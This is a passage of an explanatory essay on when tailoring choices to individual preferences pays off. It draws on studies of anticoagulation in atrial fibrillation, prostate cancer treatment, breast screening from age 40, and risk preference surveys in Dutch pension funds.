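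The studies' methods also gave different results. They included decision analysis, decision aids and probability trade-offs, in which an interviewer varies the benefit until the patient changes their choice. In three of the studies, patients would take warfarin only if it prevented at least 0.9 to 3.0 strokes a year per 100 people, which corresponds to a stroke risk on aspirin of 2% to 6%. These figures imply that warfarin roughly halves the risk, so at a 1% risk it would prevent only about 0.5 strokes per 100 people. Yet half of the patients in the general figures would take it for that benefit. Some of the apparent variation between patients may therefore come from how researchers asked.

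Even so, the average gain from following each patient's preferences was modest. Gage, Cardinalli and Owens (1998), in *Cost-effectiveness of preference-based antithrombotic therapy for patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation*, compared warfarin for everyone with a policy of prescribing warfarin or aspirin according to each patient's preferences. They projected the results over ten years for 65-year-olds:

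| Other risk factors for stroke | Gain in quality-adjusted life years | Effect on spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | saves $670 |
| One | 0.02 | saves $90 |
| Several | no substantial gain | costs more |

A gain of 0.05 years is about 18 days. It came entirely from the minority who would do better on aspirin, so each of them gained much more. If they made up a fifth of patients, their average gain would be three months. As risk factors accumulate, the benefit disappears because stroke becomes so likely that nearly everyone is better off with warfarin, however much they dislike taking it.

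### Newer drugs and shared decisions

Two changes have since moved the switching point in opposite directions. Patients with the same risk factors now have fewer strokes than they did decades ago, so they gain less from an anticoagulant, but newer anticoagulants have made treatment safer and easier. Eckman, Singer and colleagues (2010) modelled both changes for a 69-year-old man in *Moving the tipping point*. They calculated the stroke risk score at which treatment becomes worthwhile, using older and more recent stroke rates, for both warfarin and a hypothetical safer drug based on dabigatran, one of the first newer anticoagulants.

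The newer drugs, which also include apixaban, rivaroxaban and edoxaban, need no routine blood tests to adjust the dose. If that raises the second patient's utility for life on treatment from 0.90 to 0.98, a newer drug becomes the better choice at all three stroke risks in the example, even if it causes as many bleeds as warfarin. At the lowest risk the margin is tiny (0.953 against 0.950).

Such inconveniences affect what people choose. *Optimal long-term antithrombotic management of atrial fibrillation* describes a questionnaire about an imaginary patient, in which every respondent at first chose an anticoagulant over no treatment. The share choosing the drug fell to 99% if it caused brain haemorrhages in 0.1% of patients a year, to 94% if it meant taking a daily tablet, and to 89% if it meant giving up alcohol.

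Some of the remaining disagreement is about which drug to take. Wang, Lu and colleagues ran a discrete choice experiment in China, Taiwan and South Korea, reported in *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia*. Patients were generally willing to accept more non-disabling events in return for a lower risk of death or disability, but they differed in how they preferred to take the medicine. A doctor can accommodate those preferences fairly easily when several drugs are available.

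All major guidelines strongly recommend anticoagulants for people with atrial fibrillation and risk factors for stroke. The European guidelines in force in 2018 used a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which adds up points for age, sex, earlier strokes and several other conditions. According to these guidelines, the benefit was clear at 2 or more points for men and 3 or more for women, and a net benefit was likely at one point lower. For patients in that lower group, they advised doctors to consider the patient's characteristics and preferences. This fits the logic of switching points, since preferences are most likely to change the best option when the benefit is small.

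Guidelines now also call for shared decision making, in which doctor and patient discuss the risks, benefits and the patient's preferences, and decide together. Ozanne, Barnes and colleagues (2025) note in *Effectiveness of shared decision making strategies for stroke prevention* that the guidelines give little guidance on how to do this. Their trial at six American academic medical centres tested two online decision aids, which explained the drugs and the patient's own risks of stroke and bleeding. Half the patients received one to use before their appointment, and about half the clinicians received one to use during it.

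The analysis covered 1,117 patients. Those who had both aids answered 84% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 76% under usual care. They also felt less conflicted about the decision, scoring 19.5 out of 100 compared with 25.8. The clinicians' tool added only about a minute to the visit. But the aids made no important difference to treatment. In every group, clinicians reported choosing a newer anticoagulant for 64% to 70% of patients and warfarin for 7% to 9%.

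This may mean that the newer drugs suit most people, so asking about preferences rarely changes the best option. However, 71% of the patients had already been taking an anticoagulant for more than two months, and people who strongly disliked treatment had probably stopped or never started. The aids also informed patients without calculating a recommendation from their utilities, so the trial did not test the method that Protheroe and colleagues used. Some misunderstanding also remained, since patients and clinicians agreed just after the visit on which treatment they had chosen only 76% to 78% of the time, with or without the aids.

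Outside trials, as many as half of at-risk patients prescribed blood thinners never start them, and 30% to 50% of those who do start stop within a year, according to estimates cited by Ozanne and colleagues. *Limitations in Contemporary Pharmacological Stroke Prevention Therapies in Atrial Fibrillation* treats patients' preferences as one possible and "potentially modifiable" cause of undertreatment. Calling preferences modifiable makes sense if patients refuse because they misunderstand the risks. But if they understand the risks and still prefer to go without the drugs, the guideline is wrong for them and better education shouldn't change their minds.

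Misunderstanding is common. *Patients' Perceptions of Atrial Fibrillation, Stroke Risk, and Oral Anticoagulation Treatment* cites a survey in eight European countries in which 90% of patients on anticoagulants knew that the drugs thin the blood, but only 26% knew that they increase the risk of bleeding. Patients who accept treatment may be as poorly informed as those who refuse it.

### Prostate cancer and a near tie

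Men whose prostate cancer has not spread can have surgery, external radiation, brachytherapy (radiation from implanted sources) or watchful waiting, which avoids immediate treatment. Treatment lowers the chance that the cancer will spread, but can cause impotence, incontinence or bowel problems.

Basu and Meltzer estimated that individualising treatment among 65-year-old Americans would be worth $70 million a year, 100 times the $0.7 million they estimated for finding out which treatment is most cost-effective on average. Ordinary disagreement between patients can produce a ratio this large when the treatments' average results are nearly tied, so the ratio alone does not show that patients disagree enormously.

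Suppose people's gains from having treatment A instead of B follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the average gain is also 1 unit, giving everyone A is worth 1 unit per person, and individualising the choice adds only 0.08. If the average gain is 0.1, the right uniform choice is worth 0.1 and individualising adds 0.35. If it is 0.004, individualising adds 0.40, about 100 times the value of the right uniform choice. The spread of gains is the same in all three cases. As the average gain approaches zero, the value of the right uniform choice also approaches zero, while the value of individualising rises towards 0.40.

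Near ties of this kind do occur in prostate cancer. Sommers, Beard and colleagues, in *Decision Analysis Using Individual Patient Preferences to Determine Optimal Treatment*, surveyed 156 men in the Boston area who had a diagnosis but had not yet had treatment. They used the time trade-off, in which people imagine having ten years to live with a health problem and state how many of those years they would give up to be free of it. Someone who would give up 18 months gives the problem a utility of 0.85. A Markov model then estimated each man's quality-adjusted life expectancy under all four options. For a man with average preferences, the results in years include:

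| Age and tumour | Surgery | External radiation | Brachytherapy | Watchful waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, low risk | 12.8 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| 60, high risk | 9.6 | 9.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 80, low risk | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

For an 80-year-old man with a low-risk tumour, all four options are within 0.3 years of one another. But few men have average preferences. The middle 80% of answers ranged from 0.7 to 1 for erectile dysfunction and from 0.5 to 1 for bowel problems. One man in six would not give up any time to avoid any of the conditions, including metastatic cancer, so the best treatment for him is the one that keeps him alive longest.

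For 30% of the men, the best treatment differed from the best one for a man with the same age and tumour but average preferences. These men would each lose 0.13 quality-adjusted life years, or about a month and a half of perfect health, if they were treated according to average preferences. Averaged over all 156 men, the loss is about 0.04 years, or two weeks.

Preferences mattered less for younger men with more aggressive tumours, for whom surgery and external radiation were better than the other two options whatever they preferred. A 60-year-old with a high-risk tumour and average preferences would lose more than two years by choosing either of the others. A guideline can therefore rule out those two options for such patients and let them choose between surgery and external radiation.

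The precise figures are dated because much of the evidence on whether cancer spreads came from before widespread screening, and both forms of radiation have since improved. The men were also unusually well educated, and just under half of those who received the survey returned it. Madhavaram, Whitman and colleagues (2026) still found distinct groups of patients in a discrete choice experiment, *Patient preferences for treatment of intermediate risk prostate cancer*. Most men cared mainly about avoiding bowel and sexual side effects. A smaller group, in which older men and racial and ethnic minorities were more common, cared most about avoiding surgery or prolonged use of a catheter.

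Doctors can ask about these preferences before treatment starts, unlike most of the differences that mattered in the glaucoma study, *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*. But many doctors already discuss side effects and adapt their advice, so part of the $70 million may not be a new gain. Basu and Meltzer recommend that future studies account for how much doctors already individualise care.

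### When someone else pays

Basu and Meltzer's estimate also depends on patients and doctors taking costs into account. If insurance hides the costs from them, almost all the gain disappears.

Suppose a treatment costs $20,000 more than the alternative, and the insurer could use that money to produce 0.4 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) in other patients. One man would gain 1 QALY from the more expensive treatment and another would gain 0.1. After subtracting the 0.4 QALYs that other patients lose, the net gain is 0.6 for the first man and −0.3 for the second. Giving both men the more expensive treatment gains 0.3 QALYs in total, while giving it only to the first gains 0.6, so tailoring the choice to each man gains an extra 0.3. But if neither man pays, both will choose the more expensive treatment because both benefit from it, so letting them choose has the same result as giving it to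 everyone.

A third man, whose health would be worse under the more expensive treatment, would refuse it even if it were free, so insurance would not remove the gain from him. Insurance does remove the saving from people who would benefit only slightly from that treatment, and that saving was evidently most of the value in Basu and Meltzer's example.

### Free choice under a fixed budget

A public health service with a fixed budget has the same problem, since money spent on one patient can't be spent on others. *Social value and individual choice* (Espinoza, Claxton and colleagues, 2017) works out when letting patients choose raises or lowers total health. It considers a new treatment that a service would reject because its average benefit doesn't justify its cost, and assumes at first that patients, or doctors on their behalf, choose whatever is best for the patient's own health.

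Patients who would do worse on the new treatment decline it, as the service would want. Of those who choose it, some gain more health than the money could produce elsewhere, and others gain less. Free choice raises total health if the first group's total surplus is larger than the second group's total shortfall.

Espinoza and colleagues applied this to RITA-3, a British trial that compared early invasive treatment with a more conservative approach in 1,810 patients with unstable angina or a certain type of heart attack. The invasive strategy worked, but on average it was not worth its cost at £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year. From each patient's characteristics, they estimated that 34% had a surplus averaging 0.146 quality-adjusted life years and 58% had a shortfall averaging 0.099. The remaining 8% would have worse health at a higher cost.

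The shortfall is smaller per patient but affects more people, so free choice lowers total health. For the roughly 557,000 patients whom the decision would affect in the United Kingdom over ten years, the estimated loss is 4,732 quality-adjusted life years. The figures also show what two other policies would achieve, compared with conservative treatment for everyone:

| Who gets invasive treatment | Change in total quality-adjusted life years |
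|---|---|
| Only patients whose benefit justifies the cost | about +27,500 |
| Everyone whose own quality-adjusted health would improve | about −4,700 |
| Everyone who would live longer | about −16,400 |

The first row shows the value of individualising treatment when costs are included. The last row covers doctors who consider only survival. The model predicted that invasive treatment would lengthen survival for every patient in the trial, so these doctors would give it to all of them, including the 8% whose quality-adjusted health it would reduce.

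Most of these differences between patients were medical, so a service could capture part of the gain by setting separate rules for different groups. Free choice compares less favourably with such rules than with a single rule. However, detailed rules take resources to explain and enforce, and individual consultations take time. The calculation assumes that these burdens are equal. A service may also value choice for its own sake. Espinoza and colleagues leave open how much health it should give up for this, and present the 4,732 years as the amount it would have to be willing to give up.

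The case for free choice is stronger when a service would otherwise give everybody a treatment, because patients can then change the outcome only by declining it. Those who decline because the treatment would harm them improve total health, and if the alternative is cheaper, they also free money for others. In the analysis by Gage and colleagues, the patients who departed from the uniform policy switched from warfarin to aspirin. Among patients with no other risk factors for stroke, following preferences improved average health and saved money.

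## Breast screening from age 40

Screening differs from these treatments because most people who take part don't have the disease. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, can find cancer before a woman notices a lump, but it also produces false alarms in healthy women. The benefits and harms are most closely balanced for women in their 40s, who get breast cancer less often than older women.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of volunteer experts, grades preventive care for people without symptoms. Most American insurers must cover any service with an A or B grade at no charge. In 2009 the Task Force told doctors to individualise screening for women in their 40s and to take each woman's values into account, as *The limits of personalization in precision medicine* recounts. It kept that approach in 2016. In April 2024 it switched to a uniform recommendation and gave a B grade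 to a mammogram every two years for all women aged 40 to 74. According to the USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024), the recommendation covers women with dense breasts or a family history of breast cancer, but not those who have already had the disease or who carry a high-risk genetic variant such as BRCA1.

### Benefits and harms of starting at 40

The Task Force found no trials that compared different starting ages and reported deaths or illness, so it commissioned computer models. They give these estimates for 1,000 women who have a mammogram every two years until 74:

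| Outcome | Effect of starting at 40 instead of 50 |
|---|---|
| Deaths from breast cancer, all women | 1.3 fewer |
| Deaths from breast cancer, Black women | 1.8 fewer |
| False alarms | about 500 more |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 2 more (0 to 4 in different models) |

The figure of 500 comes from the Task Force's estimate that lifetime false alarms rise by about 60%, to 1,376. Some women have more than one false alarm. An overdiagnosed cancer is one that screening finds but that would never have caused a problem. Doctors can't tell which cancers these are, so women may have surgery or radiation they don't need.

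Starting screening at 40 lowers a woman's chance of dying from breast cancer by about 1 in 770 and adds half a false alarm on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much she minds a false alarm, which means further tests, sometimes a biopsy, and a period of worry.

Calculating her switching point requires a few assumptions. Suppose that avoiding a death from breast cancer gives a woman 20 more years of life, and that an overdiagnosed cancer is as bad as losing one year. Starting at 40 then gains 26 years per 1,000 women and loses 2. The remaining 24 years, spread over 500 false alarms, come to about 17.5 days each. A woman should start at 40 if she finds a false alarm less bad than losing 17.5 days of life, and wait if she finds it worse. If an overdiagnosed cancer is as bad as losing five years, the switching point falls to about 12 days. Counting the inconvenience of five extra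 mammograms would lower it further.

### Why the Task Force changed its advice

The Task Force said it expected more benefit than before mainly because breast cancer had become more common among women in their 40s, rising by an average of 2.0% a year from 2015 to 2019, and because the new models estimated a larger benefit from screening them.

Some people who commented on the draft thought the evidence was too weak and that the Task Force had played down the harms. Across nine trials, screening reduced breast cancer deaths among women aged 39 to 49 by 8%, but the margin of error ran from a 25% reduction to a 2% increase, so the trials do leave room for doubt. The Task Force replied that it uses models to complement trials when trials have already shown that a service works. That is a fair defence of screening in general, but the estimate of how much women in their 40s benefit still depends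 on the models.

Equity was another reason for starting at 40. Black women are about 40% more likely than White women to die of breast cancer, and they get triple-negative cancer, an aggressive form, about twice as often. Critics pointed out that much of the gap comes from slower follow-up and worse treatment. Black women already report having mammograms at least as often as other women (84.5% in the past two years, compared with 78% of all women). The Task Force agreed that earlier screening would not be enough. It estimated that starting at 40 prevents only about 0.5 more deaths per 1,000 among Black women than among all women.

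The B grade also makes mammograms free for some women who would otherwise have to pay. But insurers could cover screening for every woman in her 40s who wants it while doctors still treat it as an individual decision. The Task Force can't easily separate coverage from advice, because its grade determines both. A uniform recommendation does have the practical advantage of reaching women whose doctors have no time to discuss the options.

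### Disagreement since 2024

Other medical bodies still disagree about women in their 40s. The American College of Physicians recommends routine screening every two years from age 50 (ACP, 2026). It advises younger women to discuss their own risk and the benefits and harms of screening with a doctor, because the harms may outweigh the uncertain benefits. The American College of Radiology recommends a mammogram every year from 40. Together with the Society of Breast Imaging, it called the physicians' advice "outdated and hyperbolic" (The ASCO Post, *ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines*).

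The American College of Physicians drew on the same systematic reviews as the Task Force, along with Canadian and European ones, according to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*. So the disagreement probably comes more from how much each panel trusts the models and how heavily it weighs false alarms than from which studies it read. Whether the models deserve trust is a factual question, but how much a woman should mind a false alarm is a matter of preference, on which a panel has no special authority.

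The 2024 recommendation was still in force at the start of December 2026. In September, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. appointed eight new members to the Task Force, half of its total, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026). The Task Force held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025 in November, but did not take up breast screening. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports complaints from members that health department officials had removed references to race and ethnicity from a cervical cancer recommendation, changes that staff called editorial. Similar edits to the breast recommendation would remove one of the stated reasons for it.

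### What women chose after reading about the harms

If nearly all women in their 40s wanted mammograms, a uniform recommendation to screen would suit nearly all of them. Scherer, Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mammography Screening Preferences Among Screening-Eligible Women in Their 40s*, a national survey of 495 American women aged 39 to 49 with no history of breast cancer and no known BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation. The women stated their preferences before and after reading an online decision aid, which described the benefits and harms of screening in the 40s and in the 50s and gave each woman an estimate of her own ten-year risk.

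| Preference | Before the aid | After the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Delay screening instead of having it at her current age | 27.0% | 38.5% |
| Wait until 50 | 8.5% | 18% |
| Never have a mammogram | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The figures for waiting until 50 come from a report by Medindia, a health news site. They are more relevant to the 2024 recommendation than the figures for delaying, because a woman of 39 who wants to delay may want to wait only until 41.

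Many women had known little about the harms. Overdiagnosis surprised 37.4% of the women, and 33% said the information conflicted with what they had heard before, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2024). The first answers were therefore partly based on mistaken beliefs or missing information. A woman who changed her answer after learning about overdiagnosis may have disliked unnecessary treatment just as much before. If women haven't heard about the harms, high attendance at screening is weak evidence that they want it.

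An aid can also steer people by emphasizing one side or making an option seem normal. This aid compared starting in the 40s with starting in the 50s, which may have made waiting until 50 seem like the natural alternative. Every woman read the same version, so the survey can't show how much the presentation affected their answers. The survey took place in 2022, when the Task Force still called screening in the 40s an individual decision, which Scherer and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the answers.

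Several findings suggest that the aid mostly informed women rather than steering them. The share who never wanted a mammogram did not rise, as it might have if the aid had frightened women away from screening. Women who preferred to delay also had a lower risk of breast cancer than the others, so they had less to gain from starting early. Scherer told the University of Colorado that most of them gave sensible reasons, such as low risk or concern about the harms, and that only a very small minority held false ideas about the safety of mammograms (Harden 2024, *Mammograms in Their 40s?*). A stronger test would assign women at random to two equally accurate aids with different wording. If the two groups chose differently, the wording would be steering some of them, an example of the general worry that questions create the preferences they are supposed to measure.

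Random error in the answers doesn't explain the rise. If each woman had a 5% chance of giving an answer that didn't match her preference about waiting until 50, the true shares would be about 4% before the aid and 14% after it, a slightly larger increase than the one recorded.

### Strong and conditional recommendations

Many guideline panels use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Under GRADE, panels should make a strong recommendation when nearly all informed people would make the same choice, and a conditional (or weak) one for decisions like this, where many would choose differently. A doctor can usually act on a strong recommendation after a brief explanation, but should discuss what the patient wants before acting on a conditional one.

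In *Core GRADE 7*, the last of seven articles on the essentials of the system, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) explain how a panel should decide between the two. The panel starts with evidence about patients' values and works out the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important. It then weighs the benefits against the harms and burdens, considering how certain the evidence is, and states which values its recommendation assumes. A strong recommendation requires a clear balance in favour of one option and, in general, evidence of at least moderate certainty.

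A panel may make a recommendation conditional because patients want different things or because nobody knows the effects well enough. Asking patients about their preferences resolves the first problem but not the second, so a doctor needs to know which reason the panel had. Both reasons seem to apply to screening women in their 40s.

The Task Force uses its own letter grades, and its B for breast screening reflects moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit for the population as a whole. Under GRADE, the choice between a strong and a conditional recommendation also depends on how many people have preferences that would make the other option better for them. Screening from 40 could be better than waiting on average and still be the wrong choice for one woman in seven. In that case, the Task Force's B and a conditional recommendation under GRADE would both be correct.

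Scherer's results favour a conditional recommendation, because if even 14% of women would wait until 50, it is hard to say that "nearly all" would choose to start at 40. The case would be weaker if a new survey found that the 2024 recommendation had changed women's minds, although some of them might just be deferring to the Task Force.

GRADE also lets panels consider equity, cost and feasibility, which Guyatt and colleagues treat as secondary considerations that matter most from a population perspective. A panel could use equity to justify the same rule for all women even though many would prefer to wait. It should then state that equity is its reason, because a woman reading the recommendation will probably take it as advice about what is best for her.

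The Task Force tells doctors to individualise decisions, but that general reminder accompanies all its recommendations. Scherer and colleagues warn that without such language in the breast recommendation itself, doctors may not know whether to discuss the harms or only encourage women to attend screening.

### Tailoring by risk

Some researchers want to replace age-based rules with screening based on each woman's risk of breast cancer, which tailors advice to facts and not to preferences. The switching point from the earlier example shows the difference. Suppose the deaths prevented and the overdiagnosed cancers both rise in proportion to a woman's risk, while false alarms stay the same. The switching point is then about 9 days for a woman at half the average risk and 35 days for one at double. The table shows the best choice for three women who differ in how bad they find a false alarm:

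| A false alarm is as bad as losing | Half the average risk | Average risk | Double the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days of life | start at 40 | start at 40 | start at 40 |
| 12 days | wait | start at 40 | start at 40 |
| 30 days | wait | wait | start at 40 |

A doctor can use a risk score to find a woman's column in the table, but only she can say which row matches her preferences. At double the average risk, women in all three rows should start screening at 40, so the doctor doesn't need to ask. At the other two risk levels, the recommendation depends on her preferences.

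The largest test of risk-based screening so far is the WISDOM trial, which Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, in *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, published in December 2025. They assigned 28,372 American women aged 40 to 74 at random to a mammogram every year or to a schedule based on risk. The risk estimate combined nine genes, a score built from many small genetic differences, and a standard model that includes breast density. Women in the risk-based group received one of four schedules:

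| Risk group | Share of women | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2% | a mammogram or an MRI scan every six months, alternating |
| Elevated | 8% | a mammogram every year |
| Average | 63% | a mammogram every two years |
| Lowest | 27% | no screening until 50, or until risk reaches that of a typical 50-year-old |

Of the women in their 40s, 71% were in the lowest group and so received advice to wait.

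The main safety measure was the rate of cancers at stage IIB or above, the point at which survival becomes markedly worse. After a median of 5.1 years, there were 21 such cancers in the risk-based group and 31 in the annual group, or 30 and 48 per 100,000 women per year. The difference could be due to chance, but the results ruled out an increase with risk-based screening as large as 50 per 100,000 women per year, the limit the researchers had set in advance. The researchers had also hoped risk-based screening would lead to fewer biopsies, but the rate was 1,371 per 100,000 women per year, compared with 1,272 in the annual group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

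These results don't directly test the Task Force's recommendation, because the comparison group was supposed to have a mammogram every year, not every two years. The main comparison also combined all ages, so it doesn't show on its own that waiting is safe for low-risk women in their 40s. Ebell (2026) adds in *Risk-Based Mammography* that longer follow-up is needed to learn the effect on deaths.

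Many women also didn't follow their schedules. Between 20% and 60% did, depending on the year and the risk group. Women whose schedule called for fewer mammograms, or none yet, had more than the trial recommended, while women in the annual group had fewer than one a year. The risk-based group had only 8% fewer mammograms, which makes the two policies look more alike than they would if everyone had complied. Esserman and colleagues suggest that other guidelines and letters urging annual mammograms influenced the women. Some may also have understood their low risk and still wanted screening, like the woman in the first row of the earlier table. The trial used the same threshold whatever women preferred, so it can't separate these explanations.

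In *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening* (Fiscalini, Blum and colleagues, 2026), women who declined random assignment could choose their own approach, and 89% of these 18,031 women chose the risk-based one. The paper's numbers give a share of 93% among women in their 40s and 78% among those aged 70 to 74. This shows that volunteers for a study of risk-based screening mostly liked the idea. But they chose before learning their own results, so the 89% doesn't measure how many would accept advice to wait, or how they would weigh a false alarm against a missed cancer.

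A clinic could combine the two kinds of tailoring by calculating each woman's risk, then offering a decision aid to those for whom the choice is close. Women at high risk would get a firm recommendation to start at 40, and women at low risk who still wanted a mammogram could have one.

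## Dutch pension funds that must survey their members

A clinic can give each woman her own screening schedule, but many Dutch pension funds invest all their members' savings together. Most employees in the Netherlands belong to a fund for their company or industry, and its trustees decide how to divide savings between shares (equity) and safer bonds. Shares are likely to produce a higher pension but could produce a much lower one. A member who dislikes that uncertainty may want fewer shares than a colleague of the same age and salary.

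### What the law requires

The Future Pensions Act, which took effect on 1 July 2023, moves the Netherlands to pensions based on personal assets, so each member's expected pension depends on how the investments perform. Funds have until 1 January 2028 to transfer the pensions that members have already earned. According to De Nederlandsche Bank's *Pension transition and pension fund funding ratios* (2026), 34 funds had converted by 30 June 2026. They held €589 billion, about a third of all Dutch pension fund assets.

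A fund that converts must survey its members on their risk preference, meaning how much investment risk they are willing to bear. It must also establish how much they are able to bear, which is mostly a matter of fact because it depends on their age, income and other sources of retirement income. The fund combines the survey with data about its members and academic research, then sets a minimum and maximum level of risk for each age group. An age group can span at most five years (Kortleve 2025, *How much risk are participants willing and able to take*). The fund must review this decision at least every five years.

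AFM's *Leidraad risicopreferentieonderzoeken* (2023), the financial regulator's guidance on these surveys, lets funds choose their own method but sets out five criteria, known by the acronym FRAME:

- Feasible: members can answer quickly and without much effort.
- Rationalising: the design limits known errors of judgement. People misjudge small probabilities, for example, so a 50% chance makes a better question than a 1% chance.
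- Appropriate: the amounts look like the member's own retirement income, after tax and inflation and including the state pension.
- Measurable: the answers produce a number that the fund can translate into an investment policy.
- Errable: the survey can reveal which members misunderstood it.

The survey results must include a coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard economic measure of how much someone dislikes uncertainty, so asking members how willing they are to take risks in general isn't enough. The survey's options must also cover a wide range. If the riskiest option puts 80% into shares, the fund can't distinguish members who want 80% from those who want 100%. The fund must also show that the respondents in each age group resemble the rest of that group.

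### From lottery questions to a coefficient

In *Beliefs and Preferences during the Lifecycle*, Goossens and de Vries (2025) asked people to imagine that they had retired and could choose between two lifelong pensions. One paid €1,000 a month. The other paid either €2,000 or €667 a month, with equal probability.

To turn the answer into a coefficient, economists usually assume that the utility of a pension x is:

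U(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The coefficient of relative risk aversion is γ (gamma). Someone with a γ of 0 cares only about the average outcome, and a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. When γ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of x. When γ is 2, the utility of x is −1/x. The certain pension then has a utility of −1/1,000, and the gamble's average utility, (−1/2,000 − 1/667)/2, is almost the same. For this question, people should therefore take the gamble if their γ is below 2 and refuse it if their γ is above 2.

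The next question depends on the answer. Someone who refuses the gamble sees a milder one, which pays €800 instead of €667 if the toss goes badly. Someone who accepts sees a harsher one, which pays €500. Each version has its own switching point:

| Pension if the toss goes badly (€2,000 if it goes well) | Switching point (γ) |
|---|---|
| €333 | 0.5 |
| €500 | 1.0 |
| €600 | 1.5 |
| €667 | 2.0 |
| €750 | 2.9 |
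| €800 | 3.8 |
| €900 | 7.5 |

Three questions place a person in one of eight ranges of γ. Someone who refuses the gamble with €667, accepts the one with €800 and refuses the one with €750 has a γ between 2.9 and 3.8.

Once a fund knows a member's γ, it can work out what a poorly matched portfolio costs that member. It does this with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed pension that the member would find exactly as good as an uncertain one. If EU is the average utility of the uncertain pension, then:

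Certainty equivalent = [(1 − γ) × EU]^(1 / (1 − γ))

For a member with a γ of 2, the gamble between €2,000 and €800 is worth a guaranteed €1,143 a month, so a fund that gave them the certain €1,000 instead would cost them €143 a month. For a member with a γ of 5, the same gamble is worth only €945, so a fund that imposed it would cost them €55 a month.

### What five pension plans were losing

Alserda, Dellaert and colleagues used this method to estimate what members lose by sharing a portfolio (*Individual pension risk preference elicitation and collective asset allocation with heterogeneity*, 2019). In 2013 they surveyed members of five Dutch company plans and received 7,894 responses. Members of these plans already bore investment risk.

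In the main question, members chose between two pensions. The safer one paid 70% of the member's current net income if things went well and 60% if they went badly, and the riskier one paid 90% or 40%. The chance of things going well started at 10% and rose by 10 percentage points each round until the member switched to the riskier pension. Switching at 80%, for example, implies a γ between 1.8 and 2.9.

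Many people found the lottery questions hard. About 16% chose the riskier pension straight away, when it had only a 10% chance of going well, and 2% still refused it when it was certain to pay more. Alserda and colleagues replaced the first group's answers with estimates based on personal characteristics. They also combined the lottery answers with answers to two easier questions, which asked how willing members were to take risks with their pension and how they would divide it between shares and savings.

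The combined measure had a mean γ of 1.93, so the average member would be almost indifferent to the gamble between €2,000 and €667, the first in the table's middle row. The standard deviation was large, at 1.90. A member one standard deviation above the mean would accept the gamble with €900 but narrowly refuse the one with €800.

Age, sex, income, education, home ownership, having a partner and the choice of plan together explained only 5.6% of the variation, so a fund can't infer its members' preferences from its records. Some of the remaining 94.4% must be noise that no personal characteristic could predict. But it can't all be noise, because answers to each of the three questions still correlated with answers to the other two after the researchers controlled for personal characteristics. Since members answered all three in one sitting, the test doesn't show whether they would give similar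 answers a month later.

The researchers then simulated 10,000 possible economic futures for every mix of shares and bonds and compared each member's best mix with the plan's actual one. Members were losing an average of 13.76% of the value of their best possible pension, measured by certainty equivalents, or about $6,000 a year each. The loss had two parts:

| Source of the loss | Share of pension value | Per member per year |
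|---|---|---|
| The shared portfolio was too safe for the members as a group | 13.23% | $5,865 |
| Members differed, so no shared portfolio suited everyone | 0.53% | $154 |

The second row shows the value of individualising portfolios. Choosing the right shared portfolio was worth 25 times as much. In Basu and Meltzer's prostate cancer estimates, by contrast, individual choice was worth 100 times as much as finding the best treatment on average.

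### Why members' differences cost so little

The plans held between 38% and 55% of their assets in shares. In the simulation, 100% shares was the best portfolio for about 77% of members. These members differed widely in how much they disliked risk, but they were all on the same side of the switching point.

The state pension is one reason. In 1969 the economist Robert Merton showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the best share of a person's wealth to hold in equity is:

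Best equity share = equity premium / (γ × variance of equity returns)

Suppose someone should hold half of their total pension wealth in shares, according to the formula. The Dutch state pension pays a fixed amount, so it works like a safe bond. If it makes up half of that person's pension wealth, they reach the target by putting all their other pension savings into shares. Someone less averse to risk would want even more in shares, but the model rules out borrowing to buy them, so both people put 100% of their other pension savings into shares.

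The next table shows the results for a 25-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and will receive a state pension. The losses are reductions in the certainty equivalent of annual retirement income.

| γ | Best equity share | Annual loss with 40% in shares | Annual loss with 100% in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $21,008 | $0 |
| 2 | 100% | $7,655 | $0 |
| 4 | 95% | $3,291 | $20 |
| 6 | 78% | $1,550 | $367 |

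Even someone with a risk aversion (γ) of 6 loses fairly little by holding only shares. Without a state pension, that person's best equity share would be 33%, and holding only shares would cost them about $6,500 a year. Low earners get most of their retirement income from the state pension, so for someone earning $30,000, the best equity share was 100% at every level of risk aversion up to 6.

Some members lose more than the average of $154. If 77% of members lose nothing from a portfolio entirely in shares, the other 23% lose an average of about $670 a year.

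The result also depends heavily on the equity premium. Alserda and colleagues used the official figure that Dutch regulation prescribed, which was higher than estimates from market data. They repeated the calculation with lower premiums, comparing individual portfolios with the one that would be best for a member with a γ of 2:

| Equity premium | Gain from individual portfolios |
|---|---|
| Official figure | 0.53% |
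| 1 point lower | 0.90% |
| 2 points lower | 2.11% |
| 3 points lower | 2.69% |
| 4 points lower | 2.22% |

When the premium is high, nearly everyone should hold only shares. As it falls, cautious members do better with more bonds while bolder ones should still hold mostly shares, so individualising portfolios brings a larger gain. If it falls far enough, most people should avoid shares and the gain shrinks again. The figures for lower premiums slightly overstate the gain if another shared portfolio would suit members better than the one for a γ of 2. Still, a gain of around 2% seems more realistic than 0.53%, because the premiums 2 and 4 points below the official figure were closer to the estimates.

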